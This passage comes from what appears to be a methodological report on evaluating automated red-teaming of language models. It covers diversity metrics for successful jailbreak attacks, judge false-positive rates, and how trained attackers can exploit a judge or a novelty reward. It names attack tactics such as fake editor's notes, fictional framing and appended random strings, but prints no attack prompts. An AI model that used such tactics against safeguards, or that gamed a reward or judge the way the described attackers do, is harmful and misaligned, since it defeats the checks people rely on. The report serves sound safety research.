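Entropy is 0 when all the attacks fall into one category and highest when they are spread equally across the categories. In the example, where the categories match the kinds exactly, exp(H) equals the Vendi score. Tava divided H by log 8, the maximum for seven families of tactics plus "Other". In the run that ended mostly with fictional framing, this figure was between 0.29 and 0.38 over the last four updates. In the run with the most even mix, it never fell below 0.60.

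The count of categories covered is simpler still:

categories covered = number of categories with n_k ≥ 1,

where n_k is the number of successful attacks in category k. This is the only measure in the example that gives B full credit for its ten rare kinds. An attack archive uses the same idea when researchers count the cells it has filled.

Both measures depend on the list of categories. If the list contains only editor's notes, fake footnotes and "Other", B's ten rare attacks could all fall under "Other", and its count would drop from eleven to two. A list that is too fine inflates the count instead. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) built attacks from a list of 13,311 short descriptions of tactics. In one run, successful attacks used 1,414 different descriptions, which a clustering program reduced to nine families. Both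 numbers are accurate, but reporting only the 1,414 would greatly exaggerate the attacker's range.

Researchers who cluster attacks must still decide what counts as different. Some programs require them to choose the number of clusters, so that number can't serve as a result. Others need a similarity threshold. HDBSCAN, which Zymet and colleagues used, finds dense groups and leaves isolated points outside every cluster. It would probably discard B's ten single attacks as noise and return one cluster, even though those attacks are the most useful in a search for new weaknesses.

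Labels can also hide narrowing within a category. In one of the earlier runs that Tava re-examined, the attacker used its families more evenly as training went on, equivalent to going from 2.5 equally common families to 3.6. Over the same period, attacks from the same family on the same goal became more similar, with the average distance between them falling from 0.208 to 0.130.

Errors can also easily inflate a count. Each of B's ten rare kinds depends on one attack and one verdict from the judge. If the judge wrongly counts a few per cent of failed attacks as successes, some of those kinds may not belong in the count. Repeating the attack and having a person read the reply would be an easy check on any kind that appears only once.

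### How the number of attacks changes the ranking

Suppose A and B now write new attacks in the same proportions as before. After m attacks, the expected number of distinct kinds is

Σ (1 − (1 − p_k)^m),

because (1 − p_k)^m is the chance that kind k hasn't yet appeared.

| New attacks | Expected kinds from A | Expected kinds from B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
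| 100 | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 10.9 |

A is ahead after two attacks, the attackers are nearly level after ten, and B is far ahead after 100. A test with ten attacks per attacker would probably miss B's advantage. Researchers who report the number of distinct kinds of attack should therefore plot it against the number of attacks, as they would plot success against target queries.

B's original 100 attacks contained eleven kinds, but a new sample of 100 would contain only about seven on average. The list of eleven may also be incomplete. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard method in ecology and linguistics, uses the share of attacks whose kind appeared exactly once to estimate the chance that the next attack will be of an unseen kind. That chance is 10% for B and zero for A, so A's sample probably includes every kind of attack A can produce.

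Other measures change with sample size too. In sets of two attacks, the expected Self-BLEU is 0.50 for A and 0.81 for B, so A looks more varied. In sets of ten, it is 1.00 for A and 0.91 for B, so B looks more varied. A Vendi score can't exceed the number of attacks, and it tends to be too low in small samples. The most likely result of ten draws from B is nine editor's notes and one other attack, a set that scores 1.4 instead of 1.7. Unlike these measures, average distance has the same expected value at any sample size, although small samples make it noisier.

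If one attacker has more successes than another, researchers can draw the same number of successes at random from each, count the kinds of attack in each sample, and average the counts over many draws. This shows how repetitive each attacker's successes are. Researchers still need the raw count of kinds each attacker finds in an equal number of tries, because the extra kinds an attacker finds by succeeding more often should still count.

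Results from Zymet and colleagues show why both are useful. Each attempt combined a harmful request with a tactic, and a language model turned the pair into an attack. One method chose the pairs at random. The other trained a small network to predict which pairs would work, with a "subtle" setting that explored more and an "aggressive" setting that concentrated on what had succeeded. These are the results of 10,000 attempts against Llama-3-70B:

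| | Random | Subtle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different requests among successes | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Different tactic descriptions among successes | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
| Average similarity of successful attacks | 0.262 | 0.265 | 0.352 |

The aggressive setting found more requests and tactics than random choice, but its successes were more alike on average. Like attacker B, it produced a large cluster of similar attacks and many less common ones. The evidence for greater variety is stronger for the subtle setting, which found more requests and tactics with almost no increase in average similarity.

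In the same experiment against Mistral-7B, 72% of the aggressive setting's successes had distinct tactic descriptions, compared with 91% for random choice. Most of this gap arose because the aggressive setting had five times as many successes, and the share using a new tactic fell as the list grew. In batches of 500 successes, the two were nearly equal, with about 480 distinct descriptions for the aggressive setting and 500 for random choice.

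### Do the measures follow meaning or wording?

Tevet and Berant tested diversity measures by applying them to sets of sentences whose diversity they had controlled. A good measure should give the more diverse sets higher scores. They reported how well the scores matched the controlled diversity as a rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure puts the sets in the right order and 0 if there is no relation.

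For the *decoding test*, a language model wrote sets of replies at different temperatures. For the *content test*, people wrote five replies to a prompt, making their content as different as possible, then chose one of those replies and rephrased it five times. Both content-test sets varied in wording, but only the first varied in ideas. For example, "Not much" and "It was pretty dull" give the same message to someone who missed the first 20 minutes of something.

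The researchers compared automatic measures with diversity ratings by other people on three writing tasks:

| Measure | Correlation in the decoding test | Correlation in the content test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct word sequences | 0.76 to 0.91 | 0.33 to 0.57 |
| Embedding distance (Sentence-BERT) | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.59 to 0.77 |
| People's ratings | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.63 to 0.85 |

With only two levels of diversity, the highest possible correlation in the content test is about 0.87, so people came close to that maximum on their best task. Counting distinct word sequences was the best way to detect a change in temperature but a poor way to detect a change in content. Tevet and Berant conclude that raising the temperature mostly changes how a model phrases things. Researchers could therefore improve an attacker's Self-BLEU score by raising its temperature, without finding any new tactics.

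The researchers also made a harder collection in which the two kinds of set had equally varied wording. On a sample of this collection, the correlation was 0.60 to 0.75 for embedding distance and 0.70 to 0.84 for people. The encoders date from 2019 or earlier, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap between the two.

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) also found that wording measures gave overly high diversity scores, even to randomly generated sentences. This is another reason to measure variety only among successful attacks, where nonsense can't add to the score. Measures of content agreed better with diversity ratings from a language model, though those ratings may contain errors.

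These studies support embedding distance over word overlap, but they don't show that embedding distance measures variety of tactics. A set of five short replies is much simpler than a set of attacks, each with a goal, a tactic and a setting. The entropy bonus that Bullwinkel and colleagues tried, for example, raised embedding distance slightly, but the attacker changed the settings of its attacks more than the tactic.

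Researchers could adapt the content test to check a measure before relying on it. They would collect two groups of attack sets, one in which each set uses a single tactic in several settings and one in which each set uses several tactics. Attacks in both groups would have similar lengths and the same goal. If the measure can't separate the two groups, it can't support a claim about how varied the tactics are.

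### How length and wording distorted Tava's readings

Length may account for some of the narrowing in the first three runs. Tava found that, before any training, the average distance was 0.24 to 0.26 among the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 to 0.21 among the longest third. By the end of the three runs, the attacks had grown to 1.89, 1.16 and 2.07 times their initial length.

To allow for this, Tava divided pairs of attacks into three length bands, with boundaries at 184 and 244 characters. Within each band, Tava compared the trained attacker's average distance with the untrained attacker's. To get an overall figure, Tava weighted the bands by the untrained attacker's share of pairs and left out any band with too few pairs from either attacker.

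| Final check | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained spread | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Retained spread, matched for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Length matching removed roughly a fifth of the measured loss of spread, and sometimes much more. After eight of the twelve rounds, the third run appeared to have lost 21% of its spread without length matching, but only 1% with it. At the final check, the upper ends of the length-matched intervals were 0.84, 0.751 and 0.80. Tava's criterion for narrowing required the whole interval to lie below 0.75, so no run would have met it on this measure. All three intervals were below 1, however, so there was still evidence of some narrowing.

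The correction is rough because the longest band has no upper limit, and in two runs at least 92% of the trained attacker's pairs fell into it from the eleventh update onwards. Matching could also remove some real narrowing. If an attacker settles on long fictional scenes, the extra length is part of the tactic. The second run is the clearest evidence that length wasn't the whole cause, because its attacks became only 16% longer but lost at least as much spread as those in the other runs.

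In the second study, the size of the correction varied between runs. Length matching raised retained spread after 24 updates from 0.55 to 0.68 in the co-trained run, from 0.52 to 0.57 with a frozen target, and from 0.71 to 0.84 at half the learning rate. It removed about half the loss of spread in the half-rate run but only about a tenth with the frozen target, so it isn't safe to apply a correction from one attacker to another.

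Tava also measured wording, using the sets of three-word sequences in each pair of attacks on the same goal:

distance = 1 − (sequences in both attacks) / (sequences in either attack).

The wording distance was 0.95 after the first update and stayed between 0.98 and 1.04 times that value in all three runs. Over 24 updates, the same attackers lost between 29% and 48% of their embedding spread, a drop that the wording distance did not reflect.

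The measure could hardly have detected the change. Suppose two 60-word attacks begin with the same four words and share no other sequence. Each contains 58 three-word sequences, but only two appear in both, so the distance is 0.98. The co-trained attacker ended up using one opening in more than 80% of its training attacks, but a shared opening would hardly lower such a score. Word overlap worked much better on the old Gopher attacker, which repeated the same words and phrases.

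The embedding result also needs a further check, because Tava used only one encoder. The automated tactic labels relied on the same encoder, so they can't independently confirm the result.

### Scoring a method on its own reward

A novelty reward often includes a diversity measure, such as distance from earlier attacks under a particular encoder. If researchers then use that measure to compare the diversity-seeking attacker with the baseline, the diversity-seeking attacker has an unfair advantage, because it has been trained for thousands of updates to raise that score and the baseline has not.

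The attacker may also learn to exploit the measure's weaknesses. Suppose an encoder places two editor's notes far apart because one mentions gardening and the other tax. The attacker can then earn a novelty reward by adding irrelevant topics to the same trick, and the final evaluation will count those additions as diversity. A high score still shows that training raised the quantity it targeted, but it is weak evidence that the attacker found more kinds of failure.

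The overlap is sometimes less obvious. Beutel and colleagues used a style-based measure in both training and evaluation. An archive search has a similar advantage if researchers count cells in the grid that guided the search. A filter can also affect the result. Zymet and colleagues blocked each pair of request and tactic once it had succeeded, which stopped the aggressive setting from repeating its best pair. The filter is a legitimate part of the method, but a baseline could use it too.

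The easiest remedy is to measure diversity with a *held-out encoder*, one that played no part in training either attacker. Researchers choose it before the comparison, preferably from a different developer and with different training data. If the new method's advantage disappears under this encoder, its attacker had probably learned something specific to the original encoder. If the advantage remains, the evidence is stronger but still incomplete, because different encoders can share weaknesses such as sensitivity to length or topic.

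A diversity measure gives a more independent check if it is of a different type from the one used in the reward. If the reward used embedding distance, researchers can count tactics using a written list of definitions. If the reward used a list of tactics, they can measure embedding distance within each tactic. Replacing Self-BLEU with the share of distinct word sequences would add little, since both measure wording.

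*Blind human grouping* comes closest to the question of how many kinds of attack each method found. It could work as follows:

1. Draw the same number of successful attacks from each attacker, with the same mix of goals.
2. Mix the attacks and remove any record of their source.
3. Ask two people to group them independently by tactic, with a one-sentence definition for each group.
4. Report how often the two agree that a pair of attacks belongs together, and settle disagreements before revealing the sources.
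5. Count the groups that contain attacks from each attacker.

Tevet and Berant found that people struggled to judge sets of more than ten replies, which suggests showing raters attacks in small batches, with a running list of groups. People also gave low diversity ratings to varied sets when the replies were poor. Tevet and Berant reduced this problem by asking about quality separately, then telling people to ignore it when judging diversity. Rating every pair of replies cost three times as much as rating whole sets and gave worse results, with a correlation of 0.74 instead of 0.81 in the decoding test.

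Those ratings were fairly cheap, at $360 for ten ratings of each of 200 sets. Grouping attacks would take more skill and time. The blinding will be imperfect if one attacker uses a recognisable opening, but a person who recognises it can still apply the written definitions.

### A minimum set of measures

The three measures below cover most of what a comparison needs. Researchers should calculate them on successful attacks and report them separately for each training run. Self-BLEU can miss repeated tactics, and its values depend on the implementation. It is worth adding only for comparison with older papers, using the same implementation and number of texts.

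| Measure | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Distinct kinds of attack, plotted against the number of tries, with blind human grouping of at least a sample | This is the quantity in the coverage claim, and the plot shows whether the ranking depends on the budget. |
| Effective number of kinds, exp(H), calculated from the same groups on equal numbers of successes | It shows whether a long list of kinds hides an attacker that nearly always repeats one of them, as B does. |
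| Mean embedding distance between attacks on the same goal, from a held-out encoder, with and without length matching | It can detect attacks becoming more alike within a kind, which the other two measures can't. |

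## Measuring success and comparing diversity at equal success

A diversity score for successful attacks is only as good as the judge that picks them out. Let α be an attacker's true success rate, the share of its attacks that really produce the undesired behaviour. The judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that it accepts, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. On average, researchers will observe

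expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable target systems. Half of the attacks on each really succeed, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The expected success rates are still 0.46 and 0.60, which imply these error rates:

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.46 |
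| Second system | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.60 |

The same thing can happen when two attackers are tested on the same target. If the judge is more lenient with one attacker's results, that attacker will appear stronger, and running more attacks will only make the false gap look more certain.

### Judges make different mistakes on different attacks

Some attacks add meaningless strings of characters to a request. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that these attacks may be more likely to draw confused replies that a judge mistakes for compliance. They also note that the judge Huang and colleagues used for Generation Exploitation had passed replies containing only special markers, which the team then filtered out.

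The judge's errors could benefit either method. A diversity-seeking attacker writes unusual requests, which may draw replies unlike the judge's training data. A success-maximising attacker has a stronger incentive to find and repeat whatever the judge wrongly counts as a success.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight judges on the same 1,040 replies, which two Llama models gave to an attack that adds such strings. People counted 48 of the replies as successes, or 4.6%. Depending on the judge and the model, the automated success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Four of the judges made these errors:

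| Judge | Real successes missed, out of 48 | Failures accepted, out of 992 | Resulting success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| Keyword matching | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation came within a percentage point of the human success rate, but 45 of the 58 replies it counted as successes were failures. A diversity score calculated on those 58 attacks would mostly describe attacks that didn't work.

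Judges also do badly in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of 6,642 replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. With equal numbers of real successes and failures, guessing would be right half the time. The HarmBench classifier was right about as few as 45% of the replies that Llama-3.1-8B gave to unmodified requests, and up to 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. However, these figures describe hard cases, because people labelled only replies that another judge had already accepted as successes, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge should recognise. The labellers found 1,437 of the 6,642 replies harmful.

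Best-of-k success makes false positives much more damaging. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 2% of failures and an attacker never succeeds. If the errors are independent, the attacker will still appear to succeed on 64% of goals (1 − 0.98^50) after 50 tries at each. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest success rate makes many random changes to a request and keeps the best result. It fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its accepted replies that people confirmed.

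That correction leaves out real successes that the judge missed. It may also lower the score too much for an attack with several accepted replies per goal, since only one of them has to be real. A person can check more directly by reading the accepted replies for each goal until they find a real one. If they find none, the goal doesn't count as reached.

The sources disagree about how much the target affects the reliability of the judge's verdicts. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) finds that uncertainty about the verdicts depends mainly on the type of attack and is much the same across three targets. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attacks that were hardest to judge differed between targets. Both results support measuring the judge's errors separately for each attacker, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend.

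### Correcting the success rate with human labels

Rearranging the formula for expected ASR gives an estimate of the true success rate:

α = (observed ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes how to estimate the judge's error rates from a sample of replies that people have labelled. The TPR is the share of replies people labelled as successes that the judge also accepted, and the FPR is the share of replies they labelled as failures that the judge accepted. In the example above, the corrected success rate is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for the first system and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for the second. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval for this estimate and a way to allocate the labels that makes the interval narrower.

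Labelling one sample and using it for both attackers can make the comparison worse. If researchers applied the first system's error rates to the second, they would get (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 0.73, and the false gap would grow from 14 percentage points to 23.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data, though the task was marking exam answers, not attacks. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

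The interval was so wide because the correction divides by TPR − FPR, and dividing by a small number turns small errors in the estimates into large ones. For Gemma's answers, the difference was only 0.09, so the judge accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones.

Fiedler had better results with a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

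corrected rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate over all attacks − judge's rate in the sample).

Suppose people label 200 of an attacker's results and accept 48%. The judge accepts 58% of those 200 and 60% of all the attacker's results, so the sample was slightly less successful than the full set. With λ at 0.625, the corrected rate is 49%. λ is set to make the estimate as precise as possible, and it shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, leaving the human rate almost unchanged.

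In the biology test, PPI++ correctly showed Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was three times the true gap, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true value. Fiedler advises making a weaker claim when the judge is this poor, rather than searching for the correction that gives the most favourable answer.

Researchers should label a separate sample of results from each attacker. Each sample should cover many goals, because the judge may repeat one mistake on every attack for the same goal. Labellers shouldn't know which attacker produced each result. With 200 labels, a judge like the one in the first example only reduces the uncertainty from about ±7 points to about ±5.5. If the claimed advantage is five points, researchers will need many more labels or a better judge.

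### Why the training reward cannot be the only test

Training makes judge errors a bigger problem because it rewards the attacker for finding them. If the same judge also scores the test, its scores don't distinguish attacks that exploit its errors from attacks that work on the target. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own work. The table gives fuller results from their jailbreaking experiment. The general judge was OpenAI's moderation classifier, and the specific judge was a language model that checked each reply against the attack's goal.

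| Attacker | Success by the general judge | Success by the specific judge | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.01 | Not given | 0.24 |
| Success-maximising, rewarded by the general judge | 0.96 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Novelty reward | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Rewards from both judges, one attempt | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Rewards from both judges, series of attempts | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
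| The same, with variety of style rewarded | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The success-maximising attacker's reward didn't depend on the goals, so it may have scored zero with the specific judge because it drew replies that were unsafe but unrelated to the goal. In that case, a developer would need to fix the target. If the replies were harmless, the classifier was wrong to count them as unsafe, and the developer would need to fix the classifier instead. Someone has to read the replies to find out which happened.

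The attackers that Beutel and colleagues designed also scored poorly with the specific judge. Their success reward was the average of the two judges' scores, so an attack that fully satisfied the classifier but didn't address the goal still earned half the maximum reward. The researchers found that the attackers often produced such attacks. Adding a second judge to the reward therefore doesn't guarantee that the attacker will learn to satisfy that judge.

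*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) measured success with different judges from the one used in training. The team trained ten attackers, each specialising in a style such as slang or role play, and rewarded them when Llama Guard classed the attack itself as unsafe. During the test, a program chose which attacker to try next based on Llama Guard's verdicts on the target's replies. The reported success rates came from keyword matching on one set of goals and the HarmBench classifier on another. With 20 tries per goal, one version of the method succeeded on 85% of goals against Llama 2 7B, as judged by the HarmBench classifier.

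An attacker that had learned only to fool Llama Guard probably wouldn't have scored so well with a different classifier. Ziakas and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that their attackers exploited the reward. The HarmBench result supports this conclusion better than the keyword-matching result does, because keyword matching counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, even a useless one. Measured by keyword matching, the method succeeded on 100% of goals on two models within ten tries.

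Ziakas and colleagues excluded GPT-4o's verdicts because it had often marked successful attacks as harmless when the replies had a harmless style. They may well be right about GPT-4o, but human labels would have been a firmer basis for excluding it. Without such labels, it is hard to know which judge was wrong when two disagree.

Separate judges can also share weaknesses. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Llama Guard 3 and keyword matching both erred mainly by counting failed attacks as successes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when every other judge was wrong about a reply, the remaining judge's accuracy fell to as little as 17%. A majority vote would have been wrong on those replies.

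Researchers should choose the test judge before training starts and keep it out of both the reward and the choice of checkpoint. They can then use human labels on a sample to check whether the test judge made the same mistakes as the training judge.

### Why untrained attackers look varied

The untrained attacker had the highest diversity score in the jailbreaking experiment but almost never succeeded. Failed attacks can easily be more varied than successful ones because they can contain almost anything.

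Mean embedding distance averages over every pair of attacks, including failed ones. If 1% of attacks succeed, only about one pair in 10,000 consists of two successes. If 96% succeed, about 92% of pairs do. The score of 0.24 therefore mostly reflects how much one attacker's failures vary, while the score of 0.02 mostly reflects how much another's successes vary.

A researcher could exploit this by padding the success-maximising attacker's output with attacks from the untrained one. In large samples, the mean cosine distance of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the two attackers' scores. A mixture of 72% success-maximising and 28% untrained attacks would therefore succeed about 69% of the time and score at least 0.08 on diversity. These figures match the novelty-reward attacker on both published scores, although the padding adds almost no working attacks.

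The novelty reward may still have made successful attacks more varied than the baseline's. Its success rate also varied enormously between training runs. But we can't tell from these two scores alone whether the working attacks were more varied or were a repetitive set padded with failures. Padding less easily explains the diversity of Beutel and colleagues' own attackers. At their success rates, it guarantees a diversity score of only 0.04 to 0.06, and they scored 0.11 to 0.15.

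### Ways to make the comparison fairer

The simplest remedy is to score diversity only on successful attacks. With a perfect judge, an attacker then can't raise its score by adding varied failures, but a real judge can mistake some failures for successes. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of real successes and 2% of failures. About 69% of the accepted attacks are failures if the attacker's true success rate is 1%, compared with fewer than 1% if it is 80%. The weaker attacker still gets credit for varied failures, so people need to check its accepted attacks especially carefully.

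Drawing equal numbers of successes from each attacker removes the effect of sample size, but the weaker attacker's number of successes limits how large the sample can be. At a 1% success rate, 1,000 tries yield only about ten successes, and those may come from the easiest goals. In one of Tava's early runs, only 15 training goals had at least two successful attacks after the first update, compared with 89 after the last. A fair sample needs the same goals in the same proportions for each attacker, which can shrink it further.

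If the judge gives a score rather than just a yes or no, researchers can *sweep the threshold*, recalculating the diversity of each attacker's successes under stricter and stricter definitions of success. An advantage that disappears at a slightly stricter cutoff is weak evidence. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, raising the cutoff from 3 to the maximum on a five-point scale cut the success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. Another judge scored from 0 to 10 but gave mostly extreme scores, so moving its cutoff barely changed the result.

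A threshold sweep can't correct for a judge that ranks replies badly. A common measure of ranking is the probability that the judge scores a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports values from 0.48 to 0.64 for one judge, depending on the attack. Sweeping also leaves the attackers' success rates unequal. Using a different cutoff for each attacker would equalise them, but success would then mean something different for each.

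A *matched-success comparison* compares attackers at checkpoints where they succeed about equally often. This can show whether a method preserves variety or has only learned less so far. It requires many saved checkpoints and overlapping success rates. One attacker may need far more target queries to reach the same success rate, so the comparison should also report the number of queries each one used.

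Researchers can avoid choosing a single success rate by plotting a *trade-off curve*, with success on the horizontal axis and diversity on the vertical axis. Each point is a checkpoint or a training setting, such as a different KL weight. If one method's curve is higher at every success rate that both methods reach, that method produces more diverse attacks at equal success. If the curves cross, the better method depends on the success rate the developer needs.

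Beutel and colleagues plot success against diversity, but their points come from successive attempts in a series of ten, so the plot doesn't show how varied the success-maximising attacker would have been with a higher KL weight or less training. Adding those points would take more training runs, plus new attacks generated from the chosen checkpoints so that the comparison doesn't include the lucky results that may have led to their selection.

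Counting *distinct successes per query* removes the need to match success rates. An attacker gets credit only when it succeeds in a new way, so repeated successes and varied failures don't raise its score. The metric's main weaknesses are that it depends on the judge and on the rule for what counts as different. If the judge has a 2% false positive rate, an attacker that never succeeds would still be credited with about 20 successes in 1,000 tries, and each could count as a new kind of attack.

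The count also doesn't show whether a method found more kinds of attack because it explores more widely or because it succeeds more often. A trade-off curve for successful attacks helps to separate these explanations, so it complements the count.

### How matching reversed one of Tava's results

Tava's second study shows how much the point of comparison matters. After 12 updates, the attacker trained at half the learning rate had kept more of its initial spread than the co-trained attacker, but only 16% of its attacks succeeded, compared with 50% of the co-trained attacker's.

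Tava then grouped the checkpoints by the share of attacks that succeeded and averaged the retained spread in each group:

| Retained spread | Co-trained | Frozen target | Half rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| When 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| When 50% to 60% succeeded | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| When at least 70% succeeded | 0.55 | 0.51 | No checkpoints |

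At equal success, the half-rate attacker was less varied than the co-trained one. The frozen-target attacker also remained less varied than the co-trained one after matching, but the gap was only 0.04 in the highest group.

The evidence for the reversal is weak. Each condition had only one seed, and each attacker had only one to four checkpoints in each of the two middle groups. Tava also planned this analysis after the experiment had begun. In the three earlier runs, retained spread at the same update typically differed between seeds by about 0.07 from the ninth update to the twentieth. A gap of 0.18 between two single runs is larger, but much of it could still be due to chance.

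Attack length may also have contributed, because the half-rate attacker reached these success rates later in training, when its attacks had grown longer. Tava didn't report a comparison matched for both length and success. The result is a good reason to doubt that a lower learning rate preserves variety, but it doesn't establish that a lower rate reduces it.

The choice of success measure affects the matching too. By the end, all three attackers reached every development goal within eight tries, so they would have been equal on best-of-eight success, although their success rates over single attacks still differed widely. First-attempt success is rather coarse, because each of the 26 goals changes it by almost four percentage points. Tava used the share of all 208 attacks that succeeded, which was a better choice.

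Those success rates came from the HarmBench classifier, which also supplied the training reward, and no person checked its labels. If one attacker had learned to exploit the classifier more than another, the matched checkpoints would have had different actual success rates.

A stronger version of the analysis would work like this:

1. Before training, choose the success measure and the success ranges, such as 40% to 50% and 50% to 60%.
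2. Train several seeds of each attacker and save checkpoints often, especially while success is rising quickly.
3. Use development goals and a judge that played no part in training to assign checkpoints to ranges.
4. Have the chosen checkpoints write new attacks on test goals, and check that their success rates still match.
5. Measure the diversity of successful attacks, with the same mix of goals for each attacker.
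6. Average the checkpoints within each run first, then compare the runs. Ten checkpoints from one run are not ten independent results.

The new attacks in the fourth step matter because even a fixed attacker's results vary from one set of attacks to the next. When Tava had the final attackers write another set without further training, retained spread fell from 0.55 to 0.52 for the co-trained attacker and rose from 0.52 to 0.56 for the frozen-target one, reversing their order.

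### When the success rates do not overlap

Tava's half-rate attacker ended with a success rate of 53%, so it had no checkpoint to compare with the others at 70% or above. Published comparisons can have the same problem if the baseline succeeds almost every time and the new method never reaches that rate.

The first thing to try is widening each method's range of success rates. Evaluators can include earlier baseline checkpoints and baseline runs with higher KL weights, and they can train the diversity-seeking attacker for longer or with a smaller diversity reward.

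Extending a curve beyond its last point is unreliable. The half-rate attacker's spread stayed between 0.69 and 0.71 over its last four updates. As success rose further, it might have stayed there or fallen to the level of the other two. Mixing in failures to lower a baseline's success rate doesn't help either, because it creates the padded set described above.

Researchers don't need to match success rates if one attacker has both a higher success rate and more varied successes. That attacker is better on both measures, provided that the judge treats the two alike. If one attacker succeeds more often and the other's successes are more varied, researchers can report a trade-off, but they can't claim that the second is more varied at equal success. They can still compare the number of distinct successes each attacker finds with the same number of queries. This shows which attacker found more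 kinds of failure within the budget, even if its advantage came partly from succeeding more often.

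## Published comparisons of novelty rewards and generated goals

Researchers who want varied attacks can reward the attacker for novelty, give it many different goals, or do both. Hong and colleagues used a novelty reward, which Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on in *DiveR-CT*. Beutel and colleagues combined a novelty reward with generated goals. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (April 2026) relied mainly on varied goals and also tested adding a diversity reward.

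| Study | Attacker | Targets | Scale of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | GPT-2, 137 million parameters | Small GPT-2 models, Dolly 7B, Llama 2 7B | 100,000 attacks for continuing text, 40,000 for giving instructions |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-2 tuned to follow instructions | A frozen copy of the same model, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | 512,000 attacks, or 384,000 against the Llama models |
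| Beutel and colleagues | A model the size of GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo | 5,000 goals for jailbreaking, 4,664 for planted instructions |
| *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, Gemma 3 12B, Mixtral 8x22B | 36,220 requests for attacks, covering 15 goals |

The first three studies attacked models from 2024 or earlier, so their success rates are out of date, but their comparisons of training methods may still be informative.

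### Curiosity-driven red-teaming

Hong and colleagues began with plain reinforcement learning, their success-maximising baseline, and added three terms to its objective. In the notation used earlier for the KL penalty, their attacker maximises the average of

R(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) − λ log π(y) + N₁(y) + N₂(y).

R(y) is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the target's reply to attack y is toxic. The term −λ log π(y) is an entropy bonus, which is larger for attacks the attacker is unlikely to write. N₁ is the negative of the attack's Self-BLEU overlap with all the attacker's earlier attacks in training, and N₂ is the negative of its cosine similarity to them. Repeating an attack lowers its novelty, so the most rewarding attack keeps changing.

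Both novelty terms have a weight of 1, so together they can outweigh success. In the extreme case, an attack that always works but exactly matches everything in the record scores 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, while one that fails but resembles nothing in the record scores 0. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty weights need tuning to keep the novelty terms from dominating, and that the right values may depend on the model and task.

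The entropy bonus looks more powerful on paper than it proved in practice. Without the novelty terms, the derivation used earlier for the KL penalty gives an ideal attacker with

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/(β + λ)) × exp(R(y) / (β + λ)).

Hong and colleagues set β to 0.001 and λ to 0.01, so the first exponent is 1/11. Suppose again that the starting model writes 99 editor's notes for every fake footnote, and that both kinds of attack always work. A KL penalty alone would preserve this ratio, but adding the entropy bonus would cut it to about 1.5 to 1. In their experiment, however, the bonus alone raised embedding diversity only slightly and didn't affect Self-BLEU. Real training was evidently far from the ideal solution, perhaps because an attacker that never tries a fake footnote can't learn that it works.

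The evaluation used every attack generated during training, instead of new attacks from the finished attacker. It therefore tests the whole search, which suits a coverage claim, and the number of attacks equals the number of queries to the target. All the trained attackers ran for the same number of epochs, which was the number the fastest method needed to average a reward above 0.9 for ten epochs in a row.

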